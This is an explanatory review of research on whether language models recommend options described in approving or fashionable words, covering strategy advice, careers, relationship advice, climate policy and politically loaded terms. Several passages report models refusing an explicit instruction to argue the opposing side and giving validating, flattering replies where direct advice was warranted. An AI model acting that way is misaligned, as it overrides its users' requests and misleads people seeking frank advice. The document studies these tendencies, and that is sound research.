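# Do language models recommend what sounds good? Approving vocabulary and its effect on AI recommendations

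## What the bias is and how it is told apart from good judgement

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People increasingly ask these models to choose a company's strategy, a city's policy, a product to buy or the better of two essays. Researchers have noticed that the models often pick the option described in approving or fashionable words, such as "innovation", "collaboration" or "long-term". Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) nicknamed this habit "trendslop" in their article on business strategy, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. It is less clear whether the models pick these options because of the wording, or because good options tend to be described in approving words.

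In an invented example, a furniture maker asks a model to choose between two ways of handling price quotes. The first option reads, "Software drafts each quote and a clerk checks it before it goes out. Cost: $90,000 a year." The second reads, "Software writes and sends each quote without a check. Cost: $40,000 a year." The furniture maker then asks again, with the second option unchanged and the phrase "An innovative, future-ready augmentation strategy" added to the start of the first. The phrase changes nothing about the software, the clerk or the price. If the model recommends the first option in 50 of 100 runs with the plain description and in 70 of 100 with the added phrase, the phrase has raised the recommendation rate by about 20 percentage points, give or take chance.

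That difference is the wording effect, the change in how often a model chooses an option when its description changes but the facts don't. Merit is how well an option serves the stated goal, given the facts. The furniture maker has not stated a goal, so nobody can yet say which option has more merit. If it wants to cut costs, the cheaper system is probably better; if wrong quotes have been losing it customers, the clerk may well be worth the extra $50,000. Researchers can measure a wording effect without knowing which option is better, because they only need to compare the model's choices under different descriptions.

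Valence is how positive or negative a word feels to readers, and psychologists measure it by asking them. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, published ratings for about 55,000 English words and phrases. For the newer entries, raters placed each term on a seven-point scale from "very negative feelings" (−3) to "very positive feelings" (3), and Mohammad averaged the answers and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. "Banquet" scores above "funeral", for example. The ratings are very stable. When Mohammad split each term's raters into random halves, the two sets of valence scores correlated at 0.99. But raters saw each term on its own, in its main sense, and answered for English speakers in general, so a score for "disruption" is a poor guide to how the word sounds in a business school.

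Approving words that are in vogue in a particular field therefore need a separate term, fashionable vocabulary. "Augmentation" probably sounds neutral to most English speakers, but in management it means giving employees better tools instead of replacing them, and it carries approval. Praise is a narrower term for approving language that makes no checkable claim, such as "world-class". Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that praise raised the share of AI agents' picks going to a software tool, and used a script to confirm that no praise phrase contained numbers, units or words about capability. Hedges ("may", "appears") weaken a claim and boosters ("clearly") strengthen it. They matter most when a model grades written work. They are harder to handle than praise, which can be deleted without losing a claim, because a hedge can be accurate and deleting it makes the sentence claim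 more than it did.

### Three readings of the same recommendation

The model may recommend the "innovative, future-ready augmentation strategy" because the approving wording itself sways it, because it favours the policy described, or because it treats the wording as a clue to quality. The recommendation looks the same in all three cases.

A model "likes" a word, in the statistical sense used here, if the word raises an option's chances whatever the option is. This implies nothing about feelings. Moving "innovative, future-ready" to the rival option should therefore move the preference too. Language models do have preferences this shallow. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied choices with several acceptable answers and no clear winner, such as what to name a child. They examined 29 features of the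 possible answers, including length, alphabetical order, popularity and spoken sound, and found strong, reproducible preferences for or against some of them. An agreeable adjective could plausibly tip the choice of a strategy in a similar way, though strategy questions usually come with facts that naming questions lack.

A model may instead favour the policy itself rather than the word for it. In the furniture maker's case, "augmentation" means keeping the clerk, and a model that leans towards keeping people involved will choose that option whatever it is called. This leaning may be wrong, and it may persist in companies where it makes no sense, but it is not a response to the wording. Trendslop could reflect either preference, since differentiation, augmentation and long-term thinking are all fashionable terms and real policies.

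One way to distinguish the bias from good judgement is to change a policy's name but not the policy itself. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of language models' moral reasoning in healthcare decisions, did this with one option in an allocation question, keeping the case description, the two other options and the order of the questions the same. Models chose the option in 79.3% of trials when it read "decide randomly", 77.8% when it read "leave it to chance" and 73.5% when it read "flip a coin", but only 59.1% when it read "decline to choose". The rates for the three names for a random draw were within six points of each other, which suggests that the models' preference was mostly for the policy itself. The twenty-point drop is harder to interpret because declining to choose is arguably a different act from drawing lots, so the models may have responded to a changed policy. An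 experimenter who compared only "decide randomly" and "decline to choose" could easily have attributed the whole drop to wording.

The idea that an approving word may be a reasonable clue comes from a long dispute about human judgement. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same facts in logically equivalent ways, such as lives saved or lives lost. For example, people rate ground beef more favourably when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two existing explanations. One is that "lean" has pleasanter associations. The other is that a speaker who says "75% lean" implies that beef is typically fattier than this, and the listener reasonably uses that information.

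McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that it can be reasonable to respond to how an option is worded. They distinguish logical equivalence, where each description entails the other, from information equivalence, where neither description gives the listener relevant information that the other lacks. Logically equivalent descriptions can still differ in information because speakers do not choose their words at random. In one experiment that they review, participants acting as supervisors gave a larger research budget to a team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50, although the two records are the same. In a later experiment, other participants received background on either a very impressive team or a very unimpressive one and described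 its record to a manager. They cited successes more often for the impressive team. The wording is therefore evidence of the speaker's opinion, and a supervisor can reasonably take it into account.

The same could hold for a language model. Perhaps the plans people called "innovative" were, on average, somewhat better than the plans nobody praised. A model that learned this would be right to give the word some weight.

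McKenzie and colleagues themselves limit this defence to cases where whatever leads speakers to choose a wording also justifies the listener's response to it. A vendor calls its tool "world-class" whether or not it is, so approving words in advertising are almost useless as evidence. They are better evidence when the describer is disinterested and knows things the reader does not. They also become less informative as facts are added, so "innovative" adds little once the prompt contains prices and error rates.

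When a researcher assigns the approving word at random, it carries no information, but the model usually has no way to know that. A wording effect in such an experiment could therefore reflect a habit that works fairly well outside it. A researcher could reduce this ambiguity by stating in the prompt that the words were assigned at random, or by supplying every fact that the word might otherwise suggest. If the effect survives both changes, it is hard to describe as inference.

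As a second defence, McKenzie and colleagues argue that letting the wording decide is no error when a person's goals do not settle which option is best. This seems right for one person making one choice, but it is less reassuring for a model that answers millions of people, since the model may break all their ties in the same direction.

Of the three, only liking the word is clearly the bias in question. We can't judge a preference for a policy without an argument about the policy, or reliance on a clue without evidence about how good the clue is.

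### Where a preference could enter a model

Developers train a language model in stages, and a preference for certain words can arise at different stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest. The model processes an enormous body of text, and its internal numbers are adjusted so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may produce three more, as if it were completing a list. It may already prefer certain words at this point, even though no rater has scored its answers. If "innovative" mostly appears in writing that goes on to recommend the thing it describes, the model will have learned to give a recommendation a higher probability after that word.

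To turn a model that continues text into one that gives useful answers, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask raters which is better. They then use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers and tends to give higher scores to the ones raters prefer. If raters are swayed by uplifting language, the scores will reflect that. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the scores also reflect the leanings of the pretrained language model from which developers typically build the reward model.

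Preference tuning is the later training that makes a model produce answers of the kind that raters prefer. In its standard form it raises the reward model's score while penalising drift away from the starting model. Christian and colleagues give the result that this process approximates:

π_tuned(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the probability that a model gives to the answer, r the reward, β the weight on the reward, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For a choice between answers A and B to the same prompt, the constant cancels, and taking logarithms leaves a plain sum:

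log [π_tuned(A) / π_tuned(B)] = log [π_base(A) / π_base(B)] + β · [r(A) − r(B)]

A tuned model's preference for A over B is its preference before tuning plus a contribution from the reward. A preference for the word "innovative" may come from either or both, and one cannot tell from the tuned model's answers how much comes from each. Some developers skip the separate reward model and directly raise the probability of preferred answers. The same sum then applies with an implicit reward, which one can calculate from how the probabilities changed.

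An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts, products or answers. It is usually an ordinary chatbot model following written instructions, and it can give reasons, whereas a reward model returns only a number. Researchers use judges to evaluate other models, but judges can also grade essays or review papers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) survey the biases that earlier work has found in judges. These include preferences for answers in a particular position and for the judge's own output, as well as preferences connected with length and with sentiment, which is the closest of these to approving vocabulary.

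### What each test rules out

The usual tests for the bias change one thing and check whether the model's choice changes too. Most models produce their answers partly at random, so a researcher first repeats the same question unchanged to measure how much the answer varies. Any effect of wording has to be distinguishable from this variation. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, asked seven models 100 either-or questions with no checkable answer, repeating each question ten times. One question was whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue. Two models reported 100% confidence in their answers and then failed to reproduce them.

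The most direct test of the effect of approving words is to swap the descriptions. The researcher attaches the approving label to option A in some runs and to option B in others, while keeping the facts about each option the same. Merit or a preference for the policy explains a choice that stays with the same option after the swap, but neither can explain a choice that moves with the label.

Chae and colleagues show how to separate a label's effect from a judgement of the content, although their labels concerned authorship, not approval. Ten models rated sets of story elements on a seven-point scale. Each model's own picks were paired with another model's picks that it had earlier rated about equally without labels. Each set was sometimes labelled "your own selection" and sometimes the work of "another language model", regardless of who had picked it. Sets from the two true sources averaged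 4.92 and 4.91 under the "own" label, and 4.50 and 4.48 under the "other" label. The label therefore changed the average score by about 0.4, while the true source changed it by at most 0.02.

A stricter version makes the options equal in merit from the start. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026), another study of LLM judges, took two summaries drawn independently from the same model and labelled one "LLM" and the other "TradML", for traditional machine learning. In this study, showing the labels to five judge models moved between 29% and 51% of the probability towards the choice the labels favoured, with essentially no movement the other way.

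The swap works only if the label is equally true of both options. "Innovative, future-ready" can truthfully describe either the clerk or the automatic system, but "augmentation" cannot describe the automatic system, because there is no clerk for it to augment. Swapping that word would make the description false or change the policy, so the result would be weak evidence about the effect of wording. Even a clean swap does not rule out the clue reading, for the reason already given about the hidden coin.

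Swapping the order of the options controls for order effects, which are changes in choice caused by listing the same options in a different order. These effects can be much larger than the one being studied. When Wang gave two small OpenAI models a pair of identical tool listings, they picked the first-listed one about 72 points more often than the second. If the praised tool had always come first, the effect of its position would have looked like an effect of praise. Wang therefore ran every trial in both orders and averaged the results. The labels that a model answers with can also affect its choices. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a protocol for auditing demographic bias, keeps the option texts in position and changes only these labels. For one model, exchanging the letters shifted the distribution of chosen texts by 2.6 points, while replacing the letters with the words "poor",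 "rich" and "unknown" shifted it by 12.9. Experiments on approving words should therefore keep those words out of the answer labels.

Inverting the question means asking which option the furniture maker should avoid. Vardi and Sedoc had a model change a single word or short phrase, such as "better" to "worse" or "choose" to "avoid", and leave the options untouched. A model with a stable preference should then name the other option. If it names the innovative strategy both as the one to choose and as the one to avoid, it has no real preference and is only repeating the more conspicuous option. Inversion rules out this repetition but not a bias towards the word "innovative", because a model with that bias would pass the test every time by choosing the innovative option and naming the other as the one to avoid.

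Vardi and Sedoc combined these checks and also replaced a word of the context with a close synonym, but left the descriptions of the options unchanged. They counted a recommendation as unsupported if it reversed even once. Between 25 and 81 of the 100 recommendations failed, depending on the model. These figures are evidence that recommendations are fragile in general, but they don't measure bias towards approving words. Some of the failures may also be harmless. Human raters agreed only 78.5% of the time that the altered questions were as broad as the originals, and Vardi and Sedoc note that a model may reasonably change its recommendation when the options are close.

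Essays, reviews and research papers have no label to move, so the researcher rewrites the text to be more glowing or flatter while keeping the same content. For example, *VoirDire* (2026), which tests LLM judges for sensitivity to irrelevant features, asks a model to express the content of Yelp reviews more briefly and to "Keep every fact, number, name and claim". The outputs are then checked to determine which pairs are acceptable. If a rewrite is faithful, content can't be the reason for a changed score.

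It is hard to rewrite a text so that only one feature changes. *RATE* (2024), which presents a method for finding out what affects reward models' scores, shows this by having a model rewrite positive texts as negative ones and then back again. If the rewrites had changed only the sentiment, the final texts should have scored the same as the originals, but they did not. The rewriting model had also changed other things, perhaps by fixing typos or smoothing the prose. It is therefore safer to compare two texts that have both been through the rewriter than to compare a rewrite with a human original.

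### Setting wording against merit

A swap experiment also gives a rough comparison between the effect of the label and the effect of everything else. In an invented example, a model chooses option A in 80% of runs when A carries the approving label and in 40% when its rival carries it, with both figures averaged over the two orders.

Raising the chance of choosing A from 89% to 99% takes a stronger influence than raising it from 50% to 60%, so log-odds are a better scale than percentages for measuring the label's effect. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of not choosing it, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 40% becomes −0.41. The simplest model is log-odds = m ± w, where m is the effect of A's merit and w is the effect of the label. The sign is plus when A has the label and minus when the rival has it.

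| Who carries the approving label | Share choosing A | Log-odds | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% | 1.39 | m + w |
| The rival | 40% | −0.41 | m − w |
| Neither (prediction) | 62% | 0.49 | m |

Half the sum of the two observed log-odds gives m, about 0.49, so with neutral labels the model should choose A about 62% of the time. Half the difference between the log-odds gives w, about 0.90. The label outweighs merit, since A is the favourite on merit but the model chooses it less than half the time when its rival has the label.

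"Merit" is too favourable a name for m, which is the model's leaning towards A from every source except the label. That leaning includes any fixed opinion about policies, and it can be mistaken. With 100 runs per arrangement, the true rate behind the 40% could easily be anything from 31% to just under 50%, so the data would only just support the claim that the label outweighs merit.

A model with two unknowns can always fit two observations, so testing it requires a further measurement. One test is to run the neutral condition. If A wins 75% of neutral runs instead of the predicted 62%, the label adds only 0.29 to A's log-odds but 1.50 to the rival's, and 0.90 is an average of two quite different effects. Another test is to invert the question. With the label on A, a consistent language model that chooses A in 80% of runs should name it as the option to avoid in 20%. If it does so in 35%,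 part of the apparent effect of approval is echo, the tendency to name the conspicuous option whatever the question. Assuming that the echo follows the label just as w does, it accounts for 0.38 of the 0.90, leaving 0.51 for the approving word, about the same as the 0.49 for merit.

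## Advice on business strategy and everyday decisions

Romasanta and colleagues published their study of "trendslop" in March 2026. They gave language models seven common business tensions, each framed as a choice between two strategies. According to their abstract, the models mostly chose differentiation over commoditization, augmentation over automation, and the long term over the short term. Differentiation means offering something that customers see as distinct and will pay more for, while commoditization means selling a standard product and competing on price.

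*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports that the study's researchers ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They expected that advice based on the details of each case would vary, but the models usually favored the same strategy. The models often still did so when the researchers reworded the prompts or asked for pros and cons. According to the study's abstract, giving the models more detailed information about the company also had limited effect.

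According to the abstract, the models "predominantly" favoured the fashionable side, but Levina, who co-wrote the study, writes in a summary for New York University's business school that they chose it "almost uniformly". The difference matters because a model that recommends differentiation to 70 companies out of 100 may well be responding to the individual cases, while one that recommends it to 99 probably isn't.

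### When the same advice for every company is a mistake

The researchers attribute the models' choices to buzzwords. According to Rogelberg, they think models learn the connotations of words from their training text, so that "commoditization" seems outdated and "augmentation" seems progressive. But a preference for the policies themselves would produce the same choices.

"Commoditization" is an especially awkward label for a strategy because managers rarely choose it. It usually happens to them, when rival products become interchangeable and companies can compete only on price. Strategy scholars call the deliberate version cost leadership, which sounds much better. A model might reject "commoditization" because the word sounds unpleasant, or because the word usually describes a bad outcome. Offering the same low-price plan under both names would show how much the label matters.

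Choices like these also have no agreed right answer, so consistently recommending the same option is not in itself an error. Suppose differentiation is the better strategy for 70% of companies and low prices for the other 30%. An adviser who knows nothing else about a company should recommend differentiation every time, and will be right for 70% of companies. If the adviser instead chose at random, recommending differentiation 70% of the time and low prices 30% of the time, the advice would be right for only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

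Details about the company should change the recommendation only if they are strong enough to overcome this starting point:

odds for low prices, given the details = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the details are among companies that need low prices than among companies that should differentiate. The odds beforehand are 30 to 70, so the ratio has to exceed 2.3 before low prices become the better recommendation. The ratio is surely higher than that for "a discount grocer with the lowest costs in the region, whose customers compare prices every week", but far lower for "a manufacturer with 200 employees". A sensible adviser would therefore recommend differentiation to a long list of companies described as blandly as the manufacturer, and low prices to the grocer. The researchers' prediction that advice should vary is sound only to the extent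 that their cases include details as informative as the grocer's.

Romasanta and colleagues appeal to strategy theory, which they contrast with internet discourse and managerial buzzwords. In the standard theory, which owes much to Michael Porter, cost leadership is a viable strategy because the company with the lowest costs can match any rival's price and still make money. It must therefore be the right choice for many companies, and a model that hardly ever recommends it will give them bad advice. This is a good argument against recommending differentiation to everyone, but it does not show that approving vocabulary causes models to favor it.

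The value of a strategy also depends on what competitors do. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a conceptual paper on how far language models can help with strategy, argues that they mainly express the most common view in a field. It also cites Barney's description of an especially valuable strategy as one that no current or potential competitor is carrying out at the same time. By that standard, advice could be the best default for each company and still be poor advice if they all follow it. This matters less when the advice is as general as "differentiate", since two furniture makers can differentiate in unrelated ways. It matters more if the models then suggest the same way to differentiate.

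Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies instead of choosing one. Romasanta and colleagues warn against hybrid strategies that lack focus. A company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive risks paying for special features while charging the price of a plain product, and it can lose customers to specialists on either side. The warning applies best to combining differentiation with low cost. Combining automation with augmentation is often sensible, since a company can automate its invoices and still give its designers better tools.

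### What more detailed cases show

If the models have only a strong default, sufficiently specific facts should overturn it. This happened with GPT-4o in a preregistered pilot replication reported in *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* (Lerer, 2026). Lerer ran 240 trials with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering four strategic choices and three versions of the prompt. GPT-4o reversed its advice when the prompt described a specific organisation. Lerer also classed 98% of its answers to that prompt as direct, up from 72% with a generic prompt.

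This is hard to reconcile with advice that doesn't change with context. The two studies may still be compatible if Lerer's descriptions clearly favoured the less fashionable option and many of the earlier descriptions did not.

Another version of Lerer's prompt directly told the model to argue against the side it usually took. Claude failed to comply in 75.0% of these runs and GPT-4o in 27.5%. The gap was widest on collaboration versus competition, where Claude kept to collaborative language even when told to argue for aggressive, zero-sum competition. This looks more like resistance to the policy than a preference for the word "collaboration", since the instruction was clear.

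The pilot is small and has a single author. If Lerer spread the runs evenly, each model had 40 runs per prompt version, and the two percentages correspond to 30 and 11 of those runs. A gap that large on these questions is unlikely to be due to chance. But the pilot used only four questions, and asking each one ten times reveals little about how the models would answer other questions.

Models can also disagree about the same company. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) describes a firm with a fast-growing platform business, 8.2 months of cash left and debts of 3.1 times its annual operating earnings. Four simulated executives gave conflicting advice, and five models then decided how much of the firm's resources to reallocate. Their answers ranged from 6% to 21%. Claude shifted the most, arguing that the growth opportunity must dominate, and got the lowest score of the five. GPT-OSS, an open model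 from OpenAI, got the highest score by moving 12% and putting the risk of breaching loan conditions ahead of the marketing chief's urgency. The example covers only one company, so it can't show whether Claude would be as bold with another.

Models that choose "long-term" from a pair of options also don't necessarily invest for the long term. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 models play Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation in which a company must balance present profits against investment in emerging technologies. Frontier models from the second half of 2025, including GPT-5, did worse than both earlier models and MBA students, partly because they exploited the existing business at the expense of future growth.

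GPT-5 was also one of the models in the trendslop study. If it shared the general tendency in that study, it recommended the long term when choosing between two labels but neglected it when it had a budget to spend. A settled preference for long-term policies would not produce both results, which makes the label a more plausible explanation for its choice between the labels. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two tasks also differ in many other ways.

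Asking several models and combining their answers may help with some of these problems. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had language models rank business plans, 60 in each of two studies. They found that the evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but that the combined rankings tended to resemble those of human experts. Combining answers cancels out errors that differ between answers, but not a bias that every model shares. Comparing the rankings with those of experts may not reveal that bias if the experts follow the same fashions.

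### Careers, study and personal growth

"AI" is itself a fashionable word, and models often recommend the field. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for ranked lists of five recommendations on investments, fields of study, careers and startups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about study or startups, but in only 41% of those about investments. As with differentiation, these recommendations could be good advice.

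The salary experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues comes much closer to isolating the effect of the word. They used 495 pairs of real US job records, each matching an AI job with a non-AI job in the same occupation, state, industry and year. They gave the models each record's details under both job titles and asked for the annual salary. With the rest of the prompt unchanged, the AI title raised the estimate by about 10%.

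A job title, unlike empty praise, tells the reader something about the work. The AI jobs in these pairs had recorded wages that were 2.7% higher, so the models' response was nearly four times the recorded difference. This comparison may overstate the models' error, because the records give the prevailing wage, a standard figure for the type of job, rather than what the employer paid. The researchers had also matched the jobs on occupation and wage level, which left little room for recorded wages to differ. The evidence for the title's 10% effect is strong, but it is less certain how much of that effect is unjustified.

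Models show a similar lean towards growth in personal dilemmas. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendships and relationships, each with two possible courses of action. GPT-4o had separately named the main value behind each option, such as "stability" or "fulfillment", and the researchers grouped these names into four broad values. All three models chose options classed under "Exploration & Growth" significantly more often than those under "Benevolence & Connection". Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of choices unchanged.

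The models saw the dilemma and the two options when they chose, but not these value labels. So although "growth" is a fashionable word, the result is better evidence of a preference about how to live than of a wording effect. The preference may also be sound in many of these cases, since people who ask strangers whether to end a friendship have often found something wrong with it.

### Default answers and validating language

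Models also give similar answers when nothing is at stake. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026), 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries when asked to pick a word. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), a larger edition of the test, covered 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers. In 20 categories with comparable human data, such as trees and tools, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses on average, compared with 36% of people's first responses.

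The models seem to agree most where a category has one obvious example, not where the words sound nicest. They named a hammer as their tool 95% of the time, though "hammer" is not an especially pleasant word. When Parikh asked for a virtue, a category full of approving words, the most common answer, "honesty", came up only 23% of the time. The models' favourite words do include pleasant ones, such as "serendipity" in English and the words for sky, sun and peace in other languages.

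Because the models' recommendations converge, agreement between them deserves less weight. Parikh compares consulting three assistants to drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. By the same reasoning, seven models agreeing on differentiation is much weaker evidence for it than seven independent advisers agreeing would be.

Parikh also tested the effect of wording on 20 everyday decisions between two defensible options, such as renting or buying a home. For each option, the prompt either asked neutrally whether it was better or stated that it was and added "right?". Across 45 models, the effect of "right?" ranged from 32 points more agreement to 32 points less, and it tended to raise agreement in older models and lower it in newer ones. Ending the statement with "maybe?" raised agreement in every model, by 19.6 points on average, but it also made the claim weaker and so easier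 to accept.

These endings express confidence or doubt, not approval, so the results don't measure the effect of fashionable vocabulary. They do show that a single word can shift advice on the same everyday decision by tens of percentage points, and that the direction of the shift can differ between models. An approving word may therefore not always help.

When people ask for personal advice in their own words, the models supply much of the approving language themselves. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' answers with the top-voted suitable comment on each of 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship-advice forum. The study counted phrases that authorise action, such as "you can leave", and phrases that validate feelings or worth, such as "that sounds really hard" and "you deserve better". Action phrases outnumbered validating ones by about five to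 one in the human comments, but validating phrases outnumbered action phrases by about four to one in the models' answers.

One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano called her frustration "completely understandable" and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

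Van Nuenen also measured what share of the words about leaving or staying were about leaving, such as "divorce". The share was 58% in the human comments and between 20% and 40% in the models' answers. On 153 posts where at least 70% of suitable comments used words about leaving, the human share rose to 87% and the models' to between 34% and 57%. Van Nuenen interprets this as a ceiling on how directive the models will be, however clear the situation. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because every model's share rose on these posts, by 14 to 20 points, compared with 29 points for the human comments. Selecting posts by how often commenters talked about leaving also more or less guarantees a high human share.

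The forum is also a harsh standard. Its voting system rewards bluntness, and its members hear only one side of each story and rarely learn how their advice turned out. The four models were cheap, and larger models may be more direct, but lack of ability is probably not the whole explanation. When van Nuenen asked the models to answer as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%, while the gap in phrases giving permission to act widened by 77%.

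These results seem at odds with those of Chen and colleagues, whose models favoured growth over connection. Van Nuenen's models, writing freely, tended to encourage people to talk things through with their partners. The two studies used different posts and mostly different models, but the question format probably explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues made models choose an option without comment, which left no room for sympathy, hedging or a suggestion to try counselling first. A tendency found in forced choices, including those about business strategy, may therefore be weaker or absent in the longer answers people usually read.

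## Public policy advice and politically loaded wording

In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), published in *Environmental Research Communications*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović found that models favoured existing public policies over new ones. The models said yes to a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that models pick fashionable business strategies because they favour whatever sounds new.

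### New plans and existing ones

The researchers wrote 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy, and put each one to at least six of 11 models, for a total of 54,888 prompts. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) explains that the policy questions were the controlled part. They came from 24 base scenarios, which combined four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off in each scenario from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and presented the plan in every version once as a new initiative and once as existing policy. That gave 4,800 prompts per model and 28,800 answers from six chatbots.

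In one pair, a political staffer is considering a rule that would pause wind turbines during bird migration and reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

On average, the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) misreports this as "7.5 times more likely". The overall rates were 70% and 34%, so the recommendation was only about twice as likely. Those rates give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The larger figure probably comes from a regression that compares answers within the same scenario, because odds ratios tend to grow when similar cases are compared. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, and two newer models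 from 2026 showed the same pattern.

The models showed no strong sign of the bias on recipes or home heating. They suggested vegetarian or vegan dishes 40% of the time and heat pumps 21%. These are weaker tests than the policy questions because a share of heat pumps has to be judged against some idea of the right share. For cars, the models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric vehicle to a user whose old car was electric, which the researchers call a tentative result. That suggestion may also be good advice, since someone who already owns an electric car probably has a way to charge one. The models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people there buy them.

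The policy result counts against a general preference for innovation. Presenting the same trade-off as something new roughly halved the models' support for it, whereas such a preference should have raised it. But the prompts described a plan that was in fact new, which is different from praising a plan as "innovative". A model could favor options described with that word and still be reluctant to support change.

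If the word "innovative" added 0.90 to an option's log-odds, as the approving label did in the invented swap experiment earlier, support for a new plan would rise from 34% to about 56%. That would be a large wording effect, but support would still be below the 70% the same plan gets without the word when it is already in place. An experimenter could measure both effects at once by adding the word to half of the new plans and half of the existing ones.

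The form of the question matters too. The "trendslop" questions about business offered two strategies, and if both would require the company to change, reluctance to change counts equally against each. When the choice is between a new policy and leaving things alone, that reluctance counts only against the new policy.

The reluctance is also not clearly a mistake. People have made plans around an existing policy, and repealing it has drawbacks that a description of the trade-off may leave out. Human judges also tend to favor what already exists. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout that prioritized walking and cycling over driving. Participants rated it lower when told it was planned than when told it was already in place, and this difference was larger than the effect of being a cyclist or a regular driver.

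Models also tend to recommend doing nothing, or simply to say no, which may explain part of the result. In the wind turbine pair, a chatbot that answers "no" to both questions will reject the new pause and keep the old one. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with 218 pairs of moral dilemmas. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. One version asks whether you will have the friend do it. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Saying no both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second, so it can't reflect a view about what should happen to the deer.

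The share of pairs in which a model said no twice ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B, and within each family the smaller model did it more. The average across the eight models was 30% on the difficult dilemmas Lee and colleagues selected and about 17% on a random sample from the wider pool. Inaction always corresponds to "no" in this test, so it can't distinguish a reluctance to act from a bias toward the word "no". Both may be real. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research in which models preferred inaction more strongly than people do and also had a yes–no bias that people lack. Asking whether to *keep* the turbine pause, so that "yes" means leaving it in place, would help separate the two.

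Observers have long noted that language models tend to give conventional policy advice. In 2023, Biancotti and Camassa, in *Loquacity and Visible Emotion*, had ChatGPT write a policy brief for the Board of the Bank of Italy. They found that careless use could produce superficial text in a confident tone, and described a "statistical drift" towards the kind of content most common in training. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes a similar finding about early chatbots.

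### Contested political terms

Terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" describe a group and also hint at the speaker's political views. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers shift towards the views such terms suggest. They asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in the contested terms. For example, one question asked whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". Its counterpart replaced these terms with "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".

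The models answered either on a five-point agreement scale or in up to 50 words of free text, which three LLM judges placed on a five-point scale. The effect of the terms is the difference in average stance between the two versions. A reversal is a pair in which the two answers fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. Open-weight models are models that their developers let others download.

| Models | Effect, multiple choice | Reversals | Effect, free text | Reversals |
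|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 0.51 to 1.55 points | 24.0% | 0.27 to 0.92 points | 9.8% |
| Three closed | 0.16 to 1.01 points | 7.3% | 0.25 to 0.36 points | 1.2% |

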